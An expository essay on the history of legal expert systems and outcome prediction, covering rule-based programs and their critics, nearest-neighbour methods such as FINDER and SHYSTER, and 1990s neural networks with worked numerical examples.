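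One way to make such revisions easier is to give each clause of the statute its own rule or rules in the program, which is called isomorphism. When Parliament replaces a clause, the builder replaces the matching rules. Bench-Capon and Coenen suggest legislation as the obvious foundation for many legal knowledge systems, even where officials don't regularly consult it, because the materials they do use are ultimately based on it.

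The match is hard to maintain. When Morris encoded an Alberta statute on adult partnerships, a single rule about whether a couple had a valid agreement combined provisions on age, mental capacity, marriage and termination, so an amendment to any of them could affect the rule. Isomorphism also doesn't help when a ruling like the Commissioners' changes how officials must apply a statute without changing its text.

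### Leith: the builders had the wrong idea of law

Philip Leith started a doctorate on legal expert systems in about 1981 and soon became a strong critic of them. He accepts that legal knowledge was difficult to formalise, but he doesn't think more effort would have solved the problem. He thinks the builders were trying to encode a body of agreed rules that a logical procedure could apply to produce legal advice, and that no such body of rules existed. He says lawyers encouraged the builders, because British law schools at the time largely taught Hart's view that most law is settled and only marginal cases are in doubt.

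Leith's evidence comes from interviews he and John Morison held with barristers. The barristers valued knowing how to move a case forward more than knowing the law. They stressed that a clever legal argument is no use if the client is lying, and that the result of almost every case depends on the judge. Detailed argument about authorities mattered most in fields such as licensing, where businesses would pay to contest every word of the statute.

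Leith concludes that law is "agonistic", meaning that legal positions take shape in a contest between opponents. A rule base contains one reading of the law, fixed when someone wrote the rules. He imagines two people in court, each with a printout in their favor. Encoding more rules would not help the judge choose between the printouts.

This objection is strong against a program that gives a single answer to a disputed question. It is weaker against HYPO and CATO, which produce arguments for both sides. Even so, their builders also had to decide in advance which features of a case the two sides could argue about.

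Leith also has a more practical explanation for the failures: builders rarely found out what users wanted. David Bainbridge designed CASE to help magistrates with sentencing, but the program never got beyond demonstrations. Leith doubts that magistrates wanted a machine to structure their decisions. If he is right, CASE would probably have gone unused even with a perfect model of sentencing law, so its failure is weak evidence about whether law consists of rules.

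### Moles and Dayal against Zeleznikow and Hunter

Robert Moles, a legal theorist and for a time Leith's colleague in Belfast, went further, arguing that people make judgements at every stage of the legal process and that machines cannot. McCarty's TAXMAN had treated corporations, securities and dividends as fairly plain facts to which the program could apply tax law. Moles replied that each is the product of complex legal analysis, which would make even the easy inputs to a legal program open-textured.

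Between 1991 and 1993 Moles and his co-author Dayal argued about such systems with two Australian researchers, John Zeleznikow and Dan Hunter. In *Rationales for the continued development of legal expert systems*, Zeleznikow and Hunter defend the "enormous potential" of the technology and blame many of its problems on a suspicious legal profession, arguing that most lawyers are uncomfortable with computers and misunderstand AI. This discomfort and misunderstanding may explain why practising lawyers were slow to buy such programs, but they don't answer Moles's objection, which is about the nature of legal decisions. The description also doesn't fit Leith, who wrote his thesis in a computer science department.

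Bench-Capon's 1994 reply to Moles is better. He says that a rule in a program is only an instruction to draw a conclusion when certain conditions hold, and that using such rules doesn't commit anyone to the theory that law is a system of rules. To show this, he writes rules for an imaginary benefit that leaves a great deal to the judge. In simplified form:

```
award_benefit(X)   if   over_65(X)
                   and  resident_in_UK(X)
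                   and  seems_deserving(judge, X)
```

The program cannot work out whether someone seems deserving, so it can only display a message that the judge will have to decide. Even the age and residence conditions depend on the judge accepting them. If judges had always found widows deserving, the builder could add a rule saying so, but would have to label it as a generalisation from past cases that a judge is free to ignore. Bench-Capon grants that Moles's criticism may be fair to the original British Nationality Act program, but not to most later work in that tradition.

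I find the reply convincing as a defence of rules, but the program avoids Moles's objection by leaving the judgement to a person, so users who wanted help with that judgement do not get it.

### Where rules were enough

Leith's barristers dealt with disputes that people had thought worth fighting over. Bench-Capon points out that most legal decisions never lead to such disputes. Clerks in welfare and tax offices, often without legal qualifications, apply the law to routine claims every day, and usually nobody doubts which rules apply.

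His main example is a system that the British social security department used to forecast retirement pensions. Clerks had to consider contributions, marriages, children and time spent abroad. They made mistakes because there were many interacting rules and they overlooked the rare ones. The builders left out anyone who had worked abroad, since those cases were easy to spot and needed individual attention. The department handled more than 300,000 forecasts a year, and the system repaid its development cost in less than a year.

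The pension system counts against Leith's claim that legal expert systems had no real successes. He could reply that it contained little legal expertise, and Bench-Capon himself says that it required no judgement and that a conventional programming language would have been enough. The system can still count as a success if that reply is right. It did useful legal work, and it could do so because the work left little to argue about.

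### Deeper models, and rules joined to cases

Some researchers hoped to reduce the labour by encoding a different kind of knowledge. A mechanic might tell a novice that if a car won't start and its headlights don't work, the battery is probably flat. That rule is "shallow" because it leaves out how batteries, lights and engines are connected. A "deep" model would describe those connections, and a program could derive the mechanic's rule and many others from it. McCarty thought that building such a model of the relevant area of law was the most critical task in the field. Supporters of deep models expected them to make knowledge easier to acquire, maintain and reuse.

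Bench-Capon argues that a faithful translation of a statute already provides many of these benefits, and that translating a clause is simpler than getting knowledge from an expert. But the translation stops at terms such as "good cause". A deep model would have to represent how children develop, and perhaps how far away the postbox is, to deal with the six-year-old. The proposal would therefore require the most work in cases where the rules gave no answer.

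Popple proposed combining rules with cases. The program would apply the statute's rules until it reached an open-textured term, then compare the new facts with decided cases on that term, much as a lawyer would. It would show the user the closest case, the closest case with the opposite result, and how each differs from the new facts. Popple (1992) reports that SHYSTER, the case-based half of this design, performed well in two quite different areas of law. According to Morris, it was connected to a rule-based system in 2003. With this design, the builder doesn't have to reduce case law to rules, but an expert still has to choose the cases and the facts to compare.

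### A cost or a limit of principle?

Another year of expert work would probably have made the British Nationality Act program much more complete, given how quickly one student had translated most of the text. The pension system shows that such an investment could pay for itself. The main obstacle in this kind of work was the amount of expert labor it took, so it would be eased by less laborious ways of encoding rules, which may now include language models. Morris proposes giving lawyers tools as easy to use as spreadsheets, so that they can write the rules themselves without a go-between.

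Another year of work on "good cause" would have produced more rules but still left some cases uncovered. Bench-Capon argues that the law has no answer to some questions until somebody decides them, so experts could not, even in principle, have supplied rules for them beforehand.

Morris tries to soften that limit by saying that builders encode one lawyer's interpretation, not "the law". Human advisers also have to rely on an interpretation, so Morris thinks it unfair to demand perfection only from the machine. This is a good defence of programs that give advice, particularly to people who would otherwise get none, but the lawyer's interpretation still does not bind the other side.

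A program that only has to forecast what a tribunal will decide about the six-year-old needs enough decided cases about similar claimants and a way to identify those cases. It can make the forecast even if the law hasn't settled the question.

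## How did nearest-neighbour methods predict an outcome?

The first researchers to forecast decisions from past cases tried to work out how much weight judges gave each fact. In 1957 the political scientist Fred Kort studied US Supreme Court cases on a defendant's right to a lawyer. *SHYSTER*, Popple's 1993 thesis on the program of that name, explains that Kort wrote one equation per case, in which the weights of the facts present added up to the number of judges who voted for the party seeking redress. He solved the equations together to find the weights, then added up the weights of the facts in a new case to find the likely number of votes for that party. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (2020) recounts that Stuart Nagel compared three quantitative methods of predicting outcomes in 1963. Nagel also found that judges' answers to attitude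 questionnaires correlated with their votes. Reed Lawlor wrote a logical formula for each judge. His formulas correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would overrule its own precedent on the right to a lawyer, as it did in *Gideon v. Wainwright* in 1963, but they predicted a five-to-four majority and the decision was unanimous. Kort's method did not predict this change, and neither did a version of Lawlor's method that treated the court as a single body.

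### Counting the differences

A nearest-neighbour method looks for similar cases instead. Someone codes each past case as a row of yes/no facts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and codes the new case in the same way. The program counts the facts on which the new case differs from each past case, then copies the outcome of the case with the fewest differences. If some facts should count for more than others, each gets a weight, and the distance between cases x and y is

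d(x, y) = w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)².

Each squared difference is 1 if the cases differ on that fact and 0 if they agree, so when every weight is 1 the formula counts differences. A common variant takes the k closest cases and predicts the outcome most of them had. An odd k prevents a tied vote between two outcomes.

The trade-secret dispute shows the effect of the weights. The new case has all four factors: security measures (S), a confidentiality agreement (A), disclosure in negotiations (D) and a product that competitors could reverse engineer (R). It differs from P1 only on R, from P2 only on A, and from P3 on S, A and R.

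| Weights | Distance to P1 (plaintiff won) | Distance to P2 (defendant won) | Distance to P3 (defendant won) | Outcome of nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |
| A counts double | 1 | 2 | 4 | Plaintiff wins |
| R counts double | 2 | 1 | 4 | Defendant wins |

With equal weights, P1 and P2 tie as the nearest case. HYPO would leave them unranked and use both in its arguments. Taking three neighbours breaks the tie, and the defendant wins by two to one. But there are only three cases, so the vote would be the same whatever the facts of the new dispute. It also counts P3 as much as P1, although the defendant would be unwise to cite P3.

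Doubling a weight decides the case by settling whether the agreement matters more than the possibility of reverse engineering, which the precedents left open. The person who chooses the facts can also settle this without changing the weights. If the coder adds a fifth fact, "the defendant promised secrecy", which is true whenever there is a signed agreement, the agreement counts twice and the plaintiff wins.

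Distance also doesn't reflect which side a fact favours. Suppose a plaintiff took security measures and none of the other three factors is present. The only factor in the dispute helps the plaintiff, but the dispute is at distance 2 from all three precedents, and most of them went to the defendant.

### Mackaay and Robillard: equal weights

By 1973 the statistical study of law had lost some of its early promise. Goulet (1973), in *La machine et le droit et la machine du droit*, thought it had survived only because of its achievements in searching legal documents. In 1974 Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard published the first study to predict judicial decisions with nearest neighbours. McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, counts it as an early use of machine learning in law, well before the neural networks that forecast construction litigation in the 1990s.

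Mackaay and Robillard used Canadian capital gains disputes from the ten years before 1968. Canada did not yet tax capital gains, so whether a profit was taxed could depend on whether it was a capital gain or ordinary income. They gave every fact the same weight. Popple reports that they thought this more reliable than setting the weights by multiple regression, a statistical method for estimating how much each fact contributes to the outcome.

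Their caution about regression was reasonable, because legal collections often contain many facts and few cases. When Haar, Sawyer and Cummings studied zoning disputes in Connecticut in the mid-1970s, they began with 167 facts that seemed important to the courts. They used a statistical test to cut these to 40, but that was still too many for a regression, so they reduced the number again, partly by grouping facts based on their own experience and intuition. Equal weights avoid that step, but using them still assumes that, in law, no recorded fact matters more than another.

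Mackaay and Robillard's results compared favourably with those of Lawlor, who had already analysed the same Canadian cases. Sharing the cases makes the comparison fairer than most. However, Mackaay and Robillard had first removed every reference case whose outcome disagreed with the majority of its nearest neighbours, which they called "purifying" the collection.

Screening has some merit. *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021) points out that any collection of precedents probably contains some biased or incorrect decisions, and a program that copies outcomes will copy those too. But screening cannot distinguish a mistaken decision from a correct one on unusual facts. In the trade-secret example, the three precedents all lie at distance 2 from one another. The defendant won both of the cases neighbouring P1, so screening would remove P1, the only plaintiff win, and the program would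 then predict a defendant win in every dispute. Three cases are too few to test the method fairly, but a larger collection can also contain a lone decision that matters, such as a recent one that changed the law. Screening can also inflate the program's measured accuracy if the researchers apply it to the test set.

### FINDER: weights calculated from the cases

Tyree, Greenleaf and Mowbray, in *Legal Reasoning*, explain how FINDER, their program for lost-property disputes, calculates its weights. These disputes are usually between the finder and the owner or occupier of the land where the object lay, and the law on them comes entirely from decided cases. The expert coded eight of these cases, dating from 1721 to 1969, on ten yes/no facts, such as whether the object was attached to the land. Two of the eight are separate disputes from a single 1963 judgment. Tyree and colleagues thought they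 might have found as many as 20 cases, but many of the others repeated the same patterns of facts, and these eight were the ones the leading textbooks discussed.

If p is the proportion of cases in which a fact is present, FINDER gives that fact the weight

w = 1 / (p − p²).

The denominator is the variance of the fact, which measures how much it differs from case to case. A fact present in four of the eight cases gets a weight of 4, and a fact present in only one gets about 9.1. Tyree and colleagues reasoned that an expert who lists a fact that rarely varies must have had a special reason for including it. They found the weighting improved the program's performance.

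The formula does not use the outcomes of the cases. A fact that appears in one case gets the highest weight whether it decided that case or had no effect on it, so the method relies on the expert to list only facts that matter. The weights also don't break the trade-secret tie between P1 and P2, because S, A and R each appear in one or two of the three precedents and so all have a weight of 4.5. D appears in every precedent, so its variance is zero and its weight is infinite.

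Tyree and colleagues had only eight cases, too few to set some aside for testing, so they looked for other evidence that their coding had captured legally meaningful features. They linked each case to its nearest neighbour and found only one link between cases with different outcomes. They also used a standard learning program to build a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no questions that sorts the cases by outcome. The tree needed only two questions, which they took as a good sign. But as they acknowledged, two questions are not enough to cover the law of lost property, so sorting these eight cases correctly is a weak test of the coding.

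In the most interesting test of FINDER, four law students who had played no part in the coding ranked pairs of cases by similarity. FINDER agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement ranged from 0.63 to 0.88 between FINDER and the students, and from 0.65 to 0.90 among the students. This is decent evidence that FINDER's distances match a lawyer's sense of which cases are alike, though four students is a small group and judging similarity is only part of predicting an outcome.

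### From a near case to a written opinion

Tyree and colleagues considered a statistical prediction alone almost useless to a practising lawyer, who wants the arguments for and against. FINDER therefore does more than predict the outcome from the nearest case. It also finds the "nearest other", the closest case with the opposite outcome, and lists the most heavily weighted differences between that case and the new dispute.

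They illustrated this with *Parker v. British Airways*, a 1982 decision of the English Court of Appeal. Parker found a gold bracelet on the floor of an airport lounge and handed it in, asking to have it back if the owner did not appear. The airline did not find the owner, sold the bracelet and kept the money. FINDER's nearest case was *Bridges v. Hawkesworth* (1851), in which a man found banknotes on the floor of a shop, gave them to the shopkeeper to hold for the owner, and later won them back. The program predicted a win for Parker and listed the similarities, including that the object was neither hidden nor attached to the building. It also listed as a difference that the shopkeeper owned his premises while the airline only leased the lounge.

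The nearest other was *Yorkwin v. Appleyard* (1963), in which workmen found banknotes in a safe built into a cellar wall and lost their claim to them. FINDER distinguished the case because the notes were hidden and attached to the building, and the parties had an employment relationship.

The Court of Appeal also found for Parker and relied on *Bridges*, the same precedent that FINDER had picked. This is a better result than a correct prediction alone, but it is one case. The court also considered carefully whether to overrule *Bridges*, which Tyree and colleagues had not foreseen. FINDER has no means of assessing whether the nearest case was rightly decided.

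Tyree and colleagues designed three checks to guard against blunders, but had built only one. It averages the coded facts of all the cases that finders won, does the same for the cases they lost, and finds which average is closer to the new dispute. If the closer average indicates a different outcome from the nearest case, the program warns the user. A second check would compare the new dispute with two imaginary cases, the strongest possible one for each side. The third would warn the user if the new dispute lay unusually far from the cases it was supposed to resemble.

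The second check would have been worth building for disputes like the one in which the plaintiff's only factor was security measures. With equal weights, the squared distance is 2 to the plaintiff's average and 1.5 to the defendant's, so the first check would agree with the majority vote for the defendant and give no warning. The strongest imaginary case for a plaintiff has S and A, and the strongest for a defendant has D and R. The dispute is at distance 1 from the plaintiff's strongest case and 3 from the defendant's, so the second check would disagree with the vote and alert the user that something was wrong.

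### SHYSTER: weights that an expert can change

Popple's SHYSTER extended FINDER's approach to any area of case law that an expert could specify as a list of cases and facts. It calculates the weights itself, but Popple's listing of the program (1993), also titled *SHYSTER*, includes a module that lets the legal expert adjust them. In the trade-secret dispute, an expert who thought agreements mattered more than reverse engineering could break the tie by raising the weight of A. The program would then be applying the expert's opinion on the disputed point. That opinion may well be a good one, but it does not come from the three precedents.

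Another module looks for facts that depend on one another, such as the signed agreement and the promise of secrecy. Without that check, an expert might accidentally give them double weight. The choice of distance formula seems to have been less of a problem. In *SHYSTER and the calculation of distance between cases*, Popple shows that the common similarity measures reduce to three for his program.

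Like HYPO, SHYSTER can change the facts of the new dispute and report on the altered version. For the sample reports in *Example output*, Popple set a limit of two changed facts. Changing one fact in the trade-secret dispute is enough to make it match P1 or P2.

Popple tested the program on lost property, the authorisation of copyright infringement, the definition of an employee, and natural justice (the law on fair procedure in official decisions). He concluded that it was "exceptionally good at predicting results, and fairly good at choosing cases" for its arguments. The difference matters because a lawyer can win with a well-chosen precedent but cannot cite a prediction in court.

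### How far does a similar case explain a prediction?

FINDER accurately reports that it followed *Bridges*, and anyone can read that case and decide whether the comparison holds. The report explains less about why the shared facts matter. It lists the most heavily weighted similarities as reasons, but those facts have heavy weights because they seldom vary across the eight cases. A court would need a different kind of reason, such as that a shopkeeper has no claim to something he never knew was on his floor.

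The gap is easier to see when the precedents conflict. If A counts double, a program of this kind will cite P1 and distinguish P2, and if R counts double, it will do the reverse just as fluently. A lawyer could use either opinion in court, but neither includes a reason for the weight that decided the outcome.

McBride objects more generally to treating the output of machine learning as legal reasoning, because text that resembles reasoning is not evidence that any reasoning took place. Tyree and colleagues had already accepted that people do not reason the way their method did, but they argued that nobody knew how lawyers reason with precedents. They also argued that it did not matter how the program produced its advice if the report let users judge whether the advice was good. This defence is fairly strong for lawyers, who can look up both cases and notice a missing argument. Laypeople could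 not easily do that, and Tyree and colleagues said they would probably withhold doubtful advice from users who were not lawyers.

In a passage that Popple quotes, Tyree suggested that a program's reasons could be useful even if its predictions were always wrong. Popple thought this undervalued prediction, since clients also want to know their chances. Giving reasons and predicting outcomes can favour different values of k, the number of neighbours that vote. A vote among many neighbours depends less on one odd decision, so it may well give a steadier forecast. But if the vote is six to five, there is no single case for the lawyer to cite, and the five cases on the losing side may include the one most like the client's.

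## How did the neural networks of the 1990s learn to predict outcomes?

A neural network learns its weights from the outcomes of the cases in its training set. FINDER calculated its weights with a formula that did not use the cases' outcomes, and SHYSTER let an expert change its weights by hand.

### One unit and a bail decision

The basic component of a neural network is the unit, a crude imitation of a brain cell. Hunter (1996), in *Commercialising Legal Neural Networks*, explains it with an imaginary court that considers only two facts when deciding bail: whether the crime was violent and whether the defendant has prior convictions. Each fact is coded as 1 if true and 0 if false. The unit multiplies the value for violence by a weight of 0.75 and the value for convictions by a weight of 0.65, then adds the results. If the total exceeds a threshold of 1, the unit "fires", which here means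 it predicts that the court will refuse bail.

| Violent crime | Prior convictions | Weighted total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.75 + 0.65 = 1.4 | Bail refused |
| yes | no | 0.75 | Bail granted |
| no | yes | 0.65 | Bail granted |
| no | no | 0 | Bail granted |

With these numbers, the unit gives the same result as a rule that refuses bail to violent offenders with prior convictions. If the threshold drops to 0.7, violence alone is enough for a refusal, but convictions alone are not. At 0.5, either fact is enough. Changing one number can therefore replace one rule with another, and training works by changing the numbers. The arithmetic is much like Fred Kort's sums of weights from 1957.

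### Why some patterns need a hidden layer

A single unit cannot learn some simple rules. Suppose a benefit is payable to couples in which exactly one partner has a job. Let a be the weight for the first partner's job, b the weight for the second partner's, and t the threshold. The unit must fire when either partner alone has a job, so a and b must each be greater than t. It must not fire when neither has one, and since the total is then 0, t cannot be negative. It follows that a + b is also greater than t, so the unit will fire when both partners have jobs, even though those couples should not get the benefit.

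Logicians call this pattern, in which exactly one of two facts must be present, "exclusive or". Lothar Philipps, a legal philosopher in Munich, explains why a fixed weight for each fact cannot capture it in his contribution to *Rechts- und Sozialphilosophie in Deutschland heute*, edited by Alexy, Dreier and Neumann (1991). The first fact counts in favour of the result if the second is absent and against it if the second is present. Aikenhead makes the same point geometrically. If the four combinations are points on a graph, no single straight line separates the two that should produce a "yes" from the two that should not.

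Adding a hidden layer, a row of units between the inputs and the output, solves this problem. One hidden unit is enough for the couples. It can have the same weights and threshold as the bail unit, so that it fires only when both partners have jobs. The output unit then has a weight of 1 for each job, a weight of −2 for the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5. It fires when only one partner has a job, because the total is 1, but not when both do, because the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

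Most legal neural networks of the 1990s had three layers (inputs, hidden units and outputs), with every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Aikenhead cites a mathematical result that networks with at least three layers can match any set of inputs to any set of outputs, as long as no input pattern has to produce two different outputs. This result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but doesn't provide a way to find them.

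### Training by back-propagation

Back-propagation is the usual method of finding the weights. It needs units that respond gradually, because with a hard threshold a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output at all. The units therefore use an S-shaped curve, which Philipps also chose for his experiments:

o = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − t))

Here s is the weighted total, t is the threshold and o is the output, which always lies between 0 and 1. An output above 0.5 can count as a "yes". Training then goes as follows:

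1. The program gives every weight a random starting value.
2. It takes the facts of one training case and calculates the output.
3. It compares that output with the known result.
4. It changes each weight slightly, in the direction that reduces the error.
5. It does the same for the other cases, then goes through the whole set again, typically thousands of times, until the errors are very small.

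The bail unit shows what happens in step 4. Suppose the training set includes a violent first offender whom the court refused bail. The weighted total is 0.75 and the threshold is 1, so the output is 0.44, but it should be 1. The size of the correction comes from the slope of the squared error:

change in weight = r × (correct result − o) × o(1 − o) × x

The learning rate r sets the step size, and x is the value of the input. With r = 1, the change is 0.56 × 0.25 × 1, or about 0.14. The weight for violence rises from 0.75 to 0.89, the threshold falls by the same amount to 0.86, and the output for this defendant rises to 0.51. The weight for convictions stays the same because that input was 0.

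The lower threshold also affects other defendants. For someone with prior convictions and no violent crime, the output rises from 0.41 to 0.45, even though the court may have granted bail in all such cases. Later steps have to reverse part of the change, which is one reason training takes so many rounds.

Hidden units complicate the procedure because a training case records the facts and the outcome but no correct value for a hidden unit. Back-propagation solves this by sending the error at the output backwards along the connections. The larger the weight on a hidden unit's connection to the output, the larger its share of the correction.

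Minimising squared error also determines how a network handles conflicting precedents. If the court refused bail in three out of four cases with identical facts, the output with the smallest total squared error is 0.75. Filipe Borges, Danièle Bourcier and Paul Bourgine, in their contribution to the history by Bench-Capon and colleagues, claim more generally that a network trained on enough cases gives the best prediction that the recorded facts allow. This is a strong argument for forecasting with networks, but it depends on having enough cases and recording the right facts. If the fourth defendant had a more lenient judge, 0.75 is the best prediction only for someone who doesn't know which judge will sit. Hunter would add the judge's name as an input, so that the four cases no longer have identical inputs.

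### Philipps: car accidents and an imaginary tribe

Richard Belew's 1987 paper, one of the first to bring neural networks into AI and law, used them to search for documents. Philipps (1991), in *Distribution of Damages in Car Accidents Through the Use of Neural Networks*, wanted them to produce legal results. After a traffic accident, a German court may have to divide the damage between the drivers, and judges had drawn up catalogues of suggested ratios for common types of collision. But many accidents combine several familiar features, each with its own ratio, and the catalogues did not settle how to merge them. Philipps rejected a mathematical formula as too rigid because nobody could foresee its more distant consequences. He proposed training a network on the precedents, with a ratio as the output.

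According to Aikenhead, Philipps claimed that his network could mimic the results of the German courts. Apportioning damage suits a network unusually well because the answer is a percentage rather than a verdict for one side or the other. If one precedent puts 30 per cent of the damage on a driver and another with the same recorded facts puts 50 per cent, training on both pulls the output towards 40 per cent, which a court could order.

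In a more playful experiment, Philipps examined what the hidden units did. In 1957 the Danish philosopher Alf Ross had invented a Pacific tribe whose members become "tû-tû" if they break one of three taboos, such as killing a totem animal, and must then undergo purification. Ross argued that the word "tû-tû" serves only to reduce the number of rules needed. Linking three taboos directly to three ceremonies takes nine rules, but linking each taboo and each ceremony to "tû-tû" takes only six. Legal concepts such as ownership reduce the number of rules in the same way.

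In *Tû-Tû 2. Von Rechtsbegriffen und neuronalen Netzen* (1991), Philipps built a network with nine direct connections and six that ran through one hidden unit. When the weights started small, training strengthened the route through the hidden unit, which came to work like Ross's concept, but when they started large, the network relied on the direct connections. Whether a "concept" appeared inside the network therefore depended on the size of the starting weights, which had no legal meaning.

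He then gave the tribe a more developed criminal law. Four yes/no facts described each case, which makes 16 possible combinations. He trained the network on six that he considered typical.

| Did the forbidden act | Knew it | Act was justified | Believed it was justified | Result taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | No punishment |
| no | yes | no | no | Attempt |
| yes | no | no | no | Negligence |
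| yes | yes | no | no | Completed offence |
| yes | yes | no | yes | Negligence |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | No punishment |

In the fifth case, for example, someone deliberately kills a totem animal, wrongly believing that it has rabies. In the sixth, the animal has rabies and the killer knows it.

Philipps trained one network with no hidden units and another with two, then tested both on the remaining ten combinations. He judged that none of their top-ranked answers was wrong. Their most interesting disagreement was over someone who kills a totem animal for no good reason and only later learns that it was rabid. The network without hidden units classified this as a completed offence, and the other as an attempt. German criminal lawyers were divided between the same two answers.

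Philipps thought that the hidden units had allowed a more abstract comparison. The killer did no real harm but meant to do something forbidden, which is typical of an attempt. However, the case differs from the training example of an attempt on two facts, and from the completed offence and the justified killing in the last row of the table on only one fact each. A nearest-neighbour program with equal weights would therefore have had a tie between a completed offence and no punishment.

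Getting ten defensible answers from six examples is impressive, but Philipps chose typical examples and described them with distinctions that criminal lawyers had already worked out. The two networks learned the same six cases but gave different answers in the disputed one, so the precedents alone did not settle it. The answer depended on the network's layout, much as the winner of the trade-secret dispute depended on the weight given to the confidentiality agreement.

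Philipps accepted that choosing the layout was partly a legal task. He also worked on a German rule about contracts with minors. Such a contract is valid if the minor's legal representative consented beforehand. Otherwise, it has no effect until the representative approves it. If the other party then asks the representative to confirm, an approval given only to the minor loses its effect. Commentators disagree about whether the same happens to advance consent, which the statute does not cover.

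Philipps taught a network the 14 combinations of facts that the law settled and left out the two it did not. The network did not extend the rule to advance consent. Philipps had expected this, because he had copied the structure of the statute and connected the request for confirmation only to later approval. He recommended trying different layouts and matching them to the structure of the law in question, which requires someone who knows that law well.

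### PROLEXS: from an expert's weights to learned ones

PROLEXS, the Dutch system on landlord and tenant law, allows a fairly direct comparison of the two ways of getting weights because its builders tried both. According to Aikenhead, the early versions stored each past case as a list of weighted conditions with a threshold. For a new dispute, the program added up the weights of the conditions that were present and treated the dispute as analogous to the stored case if the total reached that case's threshold. Each stored case therefore worked very much like the bail unit, with weights set by an expert.

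The team found that experts had great difficulty choosing these numbers. A tenancy lawyer, for example, may know that a tenant's illness matters without knowing whether it deserves 0.4 or 0.6. In the later version, the team removed the stored cases from this part of the program and trained a network with a hidden layer, which took the conditions as inputs and predicted whether an open-textured term applied. Conventional methods still handled other parts of the problem.

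The builders claimed that training could produce more discerning weights than an expert could. It may well have done so, though they had too few court cases and added hypothetical ones to the training data. The change also made predictions harder to trace to a particular case. The old version could identify the stored case whose threshold the new facts had reached, while the network spreads the influence of every case across all its weights.

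### The Theft Act and the "law machine"

John Hobson and David Slee applied a neural network to the whole offence of theft. They took its inputs from the wording of the Theft Act 1968, the English statute that defines the offence. These included whether the person was dishonest, believed in a legal right to the property, and intended to deprive the owner of it permanently. They read each set of facts, marked each concept as present or absent, and trained the network to give a verdict of theft or not theft. According to Hunter, they used leading cases and added hypothetical ones.

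Hobson and Slee claimed that a network could learn to classify cases under the Act. According to Aikenhead, the network succeeded if it gave the answer its creators would have given from the same list of concepts. This tests whether training can recover the connection between the concepts and the verdict, but not whether a court would have agreed with the list.

In a series of articles from 1989 to 1993, the American law professor David Warner described steps towards a "law machine". He believed that lawyers work on the parts of a problem in parallel, with each partial answer changing the others. He considered ordinary computers inadequate for this because they take one step at a time, and thought a neural network was suitable because its units all influence one another. Aikenhead replied that an ordinary tree of questions can represent problems in which one answer changes which question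 comes next.

The network Warner actually built was more modest and dealt with the formation of contracts. All of its training cases were hypothetical. Hunter bases a simple example on it, with offer and acceptance as inputs and a valid contract as the output. If a contract requires both, a single unit with the weights and threshold of the bail example can represent the rule, and so can one line of Prolog. Such a small example can show that the method works, but it gives little reason to prefer a network to a written rule.

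### Getting rules back out of a network

Laurent Bochereau, Danièle Bourcier and Paul Bourgine wanted written rules as well as predictions. Their paper *Extracting legal knowledge by means of a multilayer neural network* (1991) applied a network to French municipal case law. They proposed ways to turn the trained network into logical rules that a conventional expert system could use. The rules would come from training instead of a knowledge engineer, and the finished system would still reason step by step.

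The simplest way to extract rules is to try every combination of inputs. For the network that decides on the couples' benefit, there are four. Two of them produce a "yes", so the extracted rules are:

```
benefit   if   first partner has a job
          and  second partner does not

benefit   if   second partner has a job
          and  first partner does not
```

This soon becomes impractical, because ten yes/no facts have 1,024 combinations and each further fact doubles the number. A program can save time by using the weights to find small groups of facts that guarantee the result whatever the other facts are. In the bail unit, violence and convictions together form such a group. With the threshold lowered to 0.7, violence alone is enough, and the extracted rule has only one condition.

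In the history by Bench-Capon and colleagues, Borges, Bourcier and Bourgine describe a trained network as dividing all possible combinations of facts into regions, one for each decision. A program can write out each region as a set of rules or arrange all the regions as a decision tree. Warner instead wanted the program to produce rules on the spot in answer to a user's questions, which Aikenhead thought might be more flexible.

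The PROLEXS team considered two ways to explain a result without extracting rules. The program could list the facts that counted for and against the result, or show the user the training cases. According to Aikenhead, the team found neither satisfactory because the user still had to work out why the information supported the answer.

Extracted rules are easier to read than the network itself, but they are only as reliable as the network and the cases used to train it. If the training set contains no violent first offenders, the network will still predict an outcome for them, and extraction will turn that prediction into a rule that looks as authoritative as the others. Trevor Bench-Capon later used an invented welfare benefit to test whether a network that predicts well has also learned the right conditions.

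*Using genetic algorithms to inductively reason with cases in the legal domain* (Pannu, 1995) describes work at the University of Pittsburgh that used a genetic algorithm, although later surveys sometimes list it with these neural networks. A genetic algorithm starts with a collection of candidate solutions and scores each one. It discards the worst, makes new candidates by combining and randomly altering the best, and repeats the process. It does not need units or back-propagation. Pannu's work belongs in the same history because the method also learns from cases, but it is not evidence about how well neural networks predict.

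### Which work the networks saved

With training, experts no longer had to choose the weights, which the experts on PROLEXS had been unable to do, or write down how the facts combined to produce a result. Updating also became easier. Aikenhead notes that the builder could add a new decision by training the network on it, and could deal with a new interpretation of old cases by retraining. But if the new interpretation depends on a fact that nobody recorded because it had not seemed important, someone has to go back to the judgments to find it before retraining.

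People still had to choose which features of a case to give the network. Hunter says that builders must first identify the features that will matter to all the relevant judges, though they need not decide how much each one matters. Bench-Capon's experiment suggested that a network could cope with many irrelevant inputs. Builders could therefore include features they were unsure about, but the network could not use any feature they left out.

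Coding took more work because the networks needed so many cases. Hunter thought a network needed at least hundreds of cases, and ideally thousands. A thousand cases with ten facts each would take 10,000 entries, more than twice as many as CATO needed. Several of these teams invented cases because many areas of law did not have that many reported decisions. Someone then had to decide the outcome of each invented case, so the legal knowledge again came from an expert.

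Builders also had new technical choices to make. Aikenhead notes that the number of hidden units, the learning rate and even the order of the training cases can change a network's answers, and that most legal writers on the subject did not discuss these factors. Philipps is a partial exception, since he reported how the starting weights and the layout changed his results.

Often a person had to answer the hardest legal question before the network received any input. Suppose someone takes money from an employer's till, leaves a note and means to pay it back on Friday. A lawyer would want to argue about whether this is dishonest. In Hobson and Slee's system, dishonesty is an input, so the person coding the case must decide the question first and enter 1 or 0. Aikenhead concludes that their work shows networks can sort cases into legal categories, but not that they can resolve open texture.

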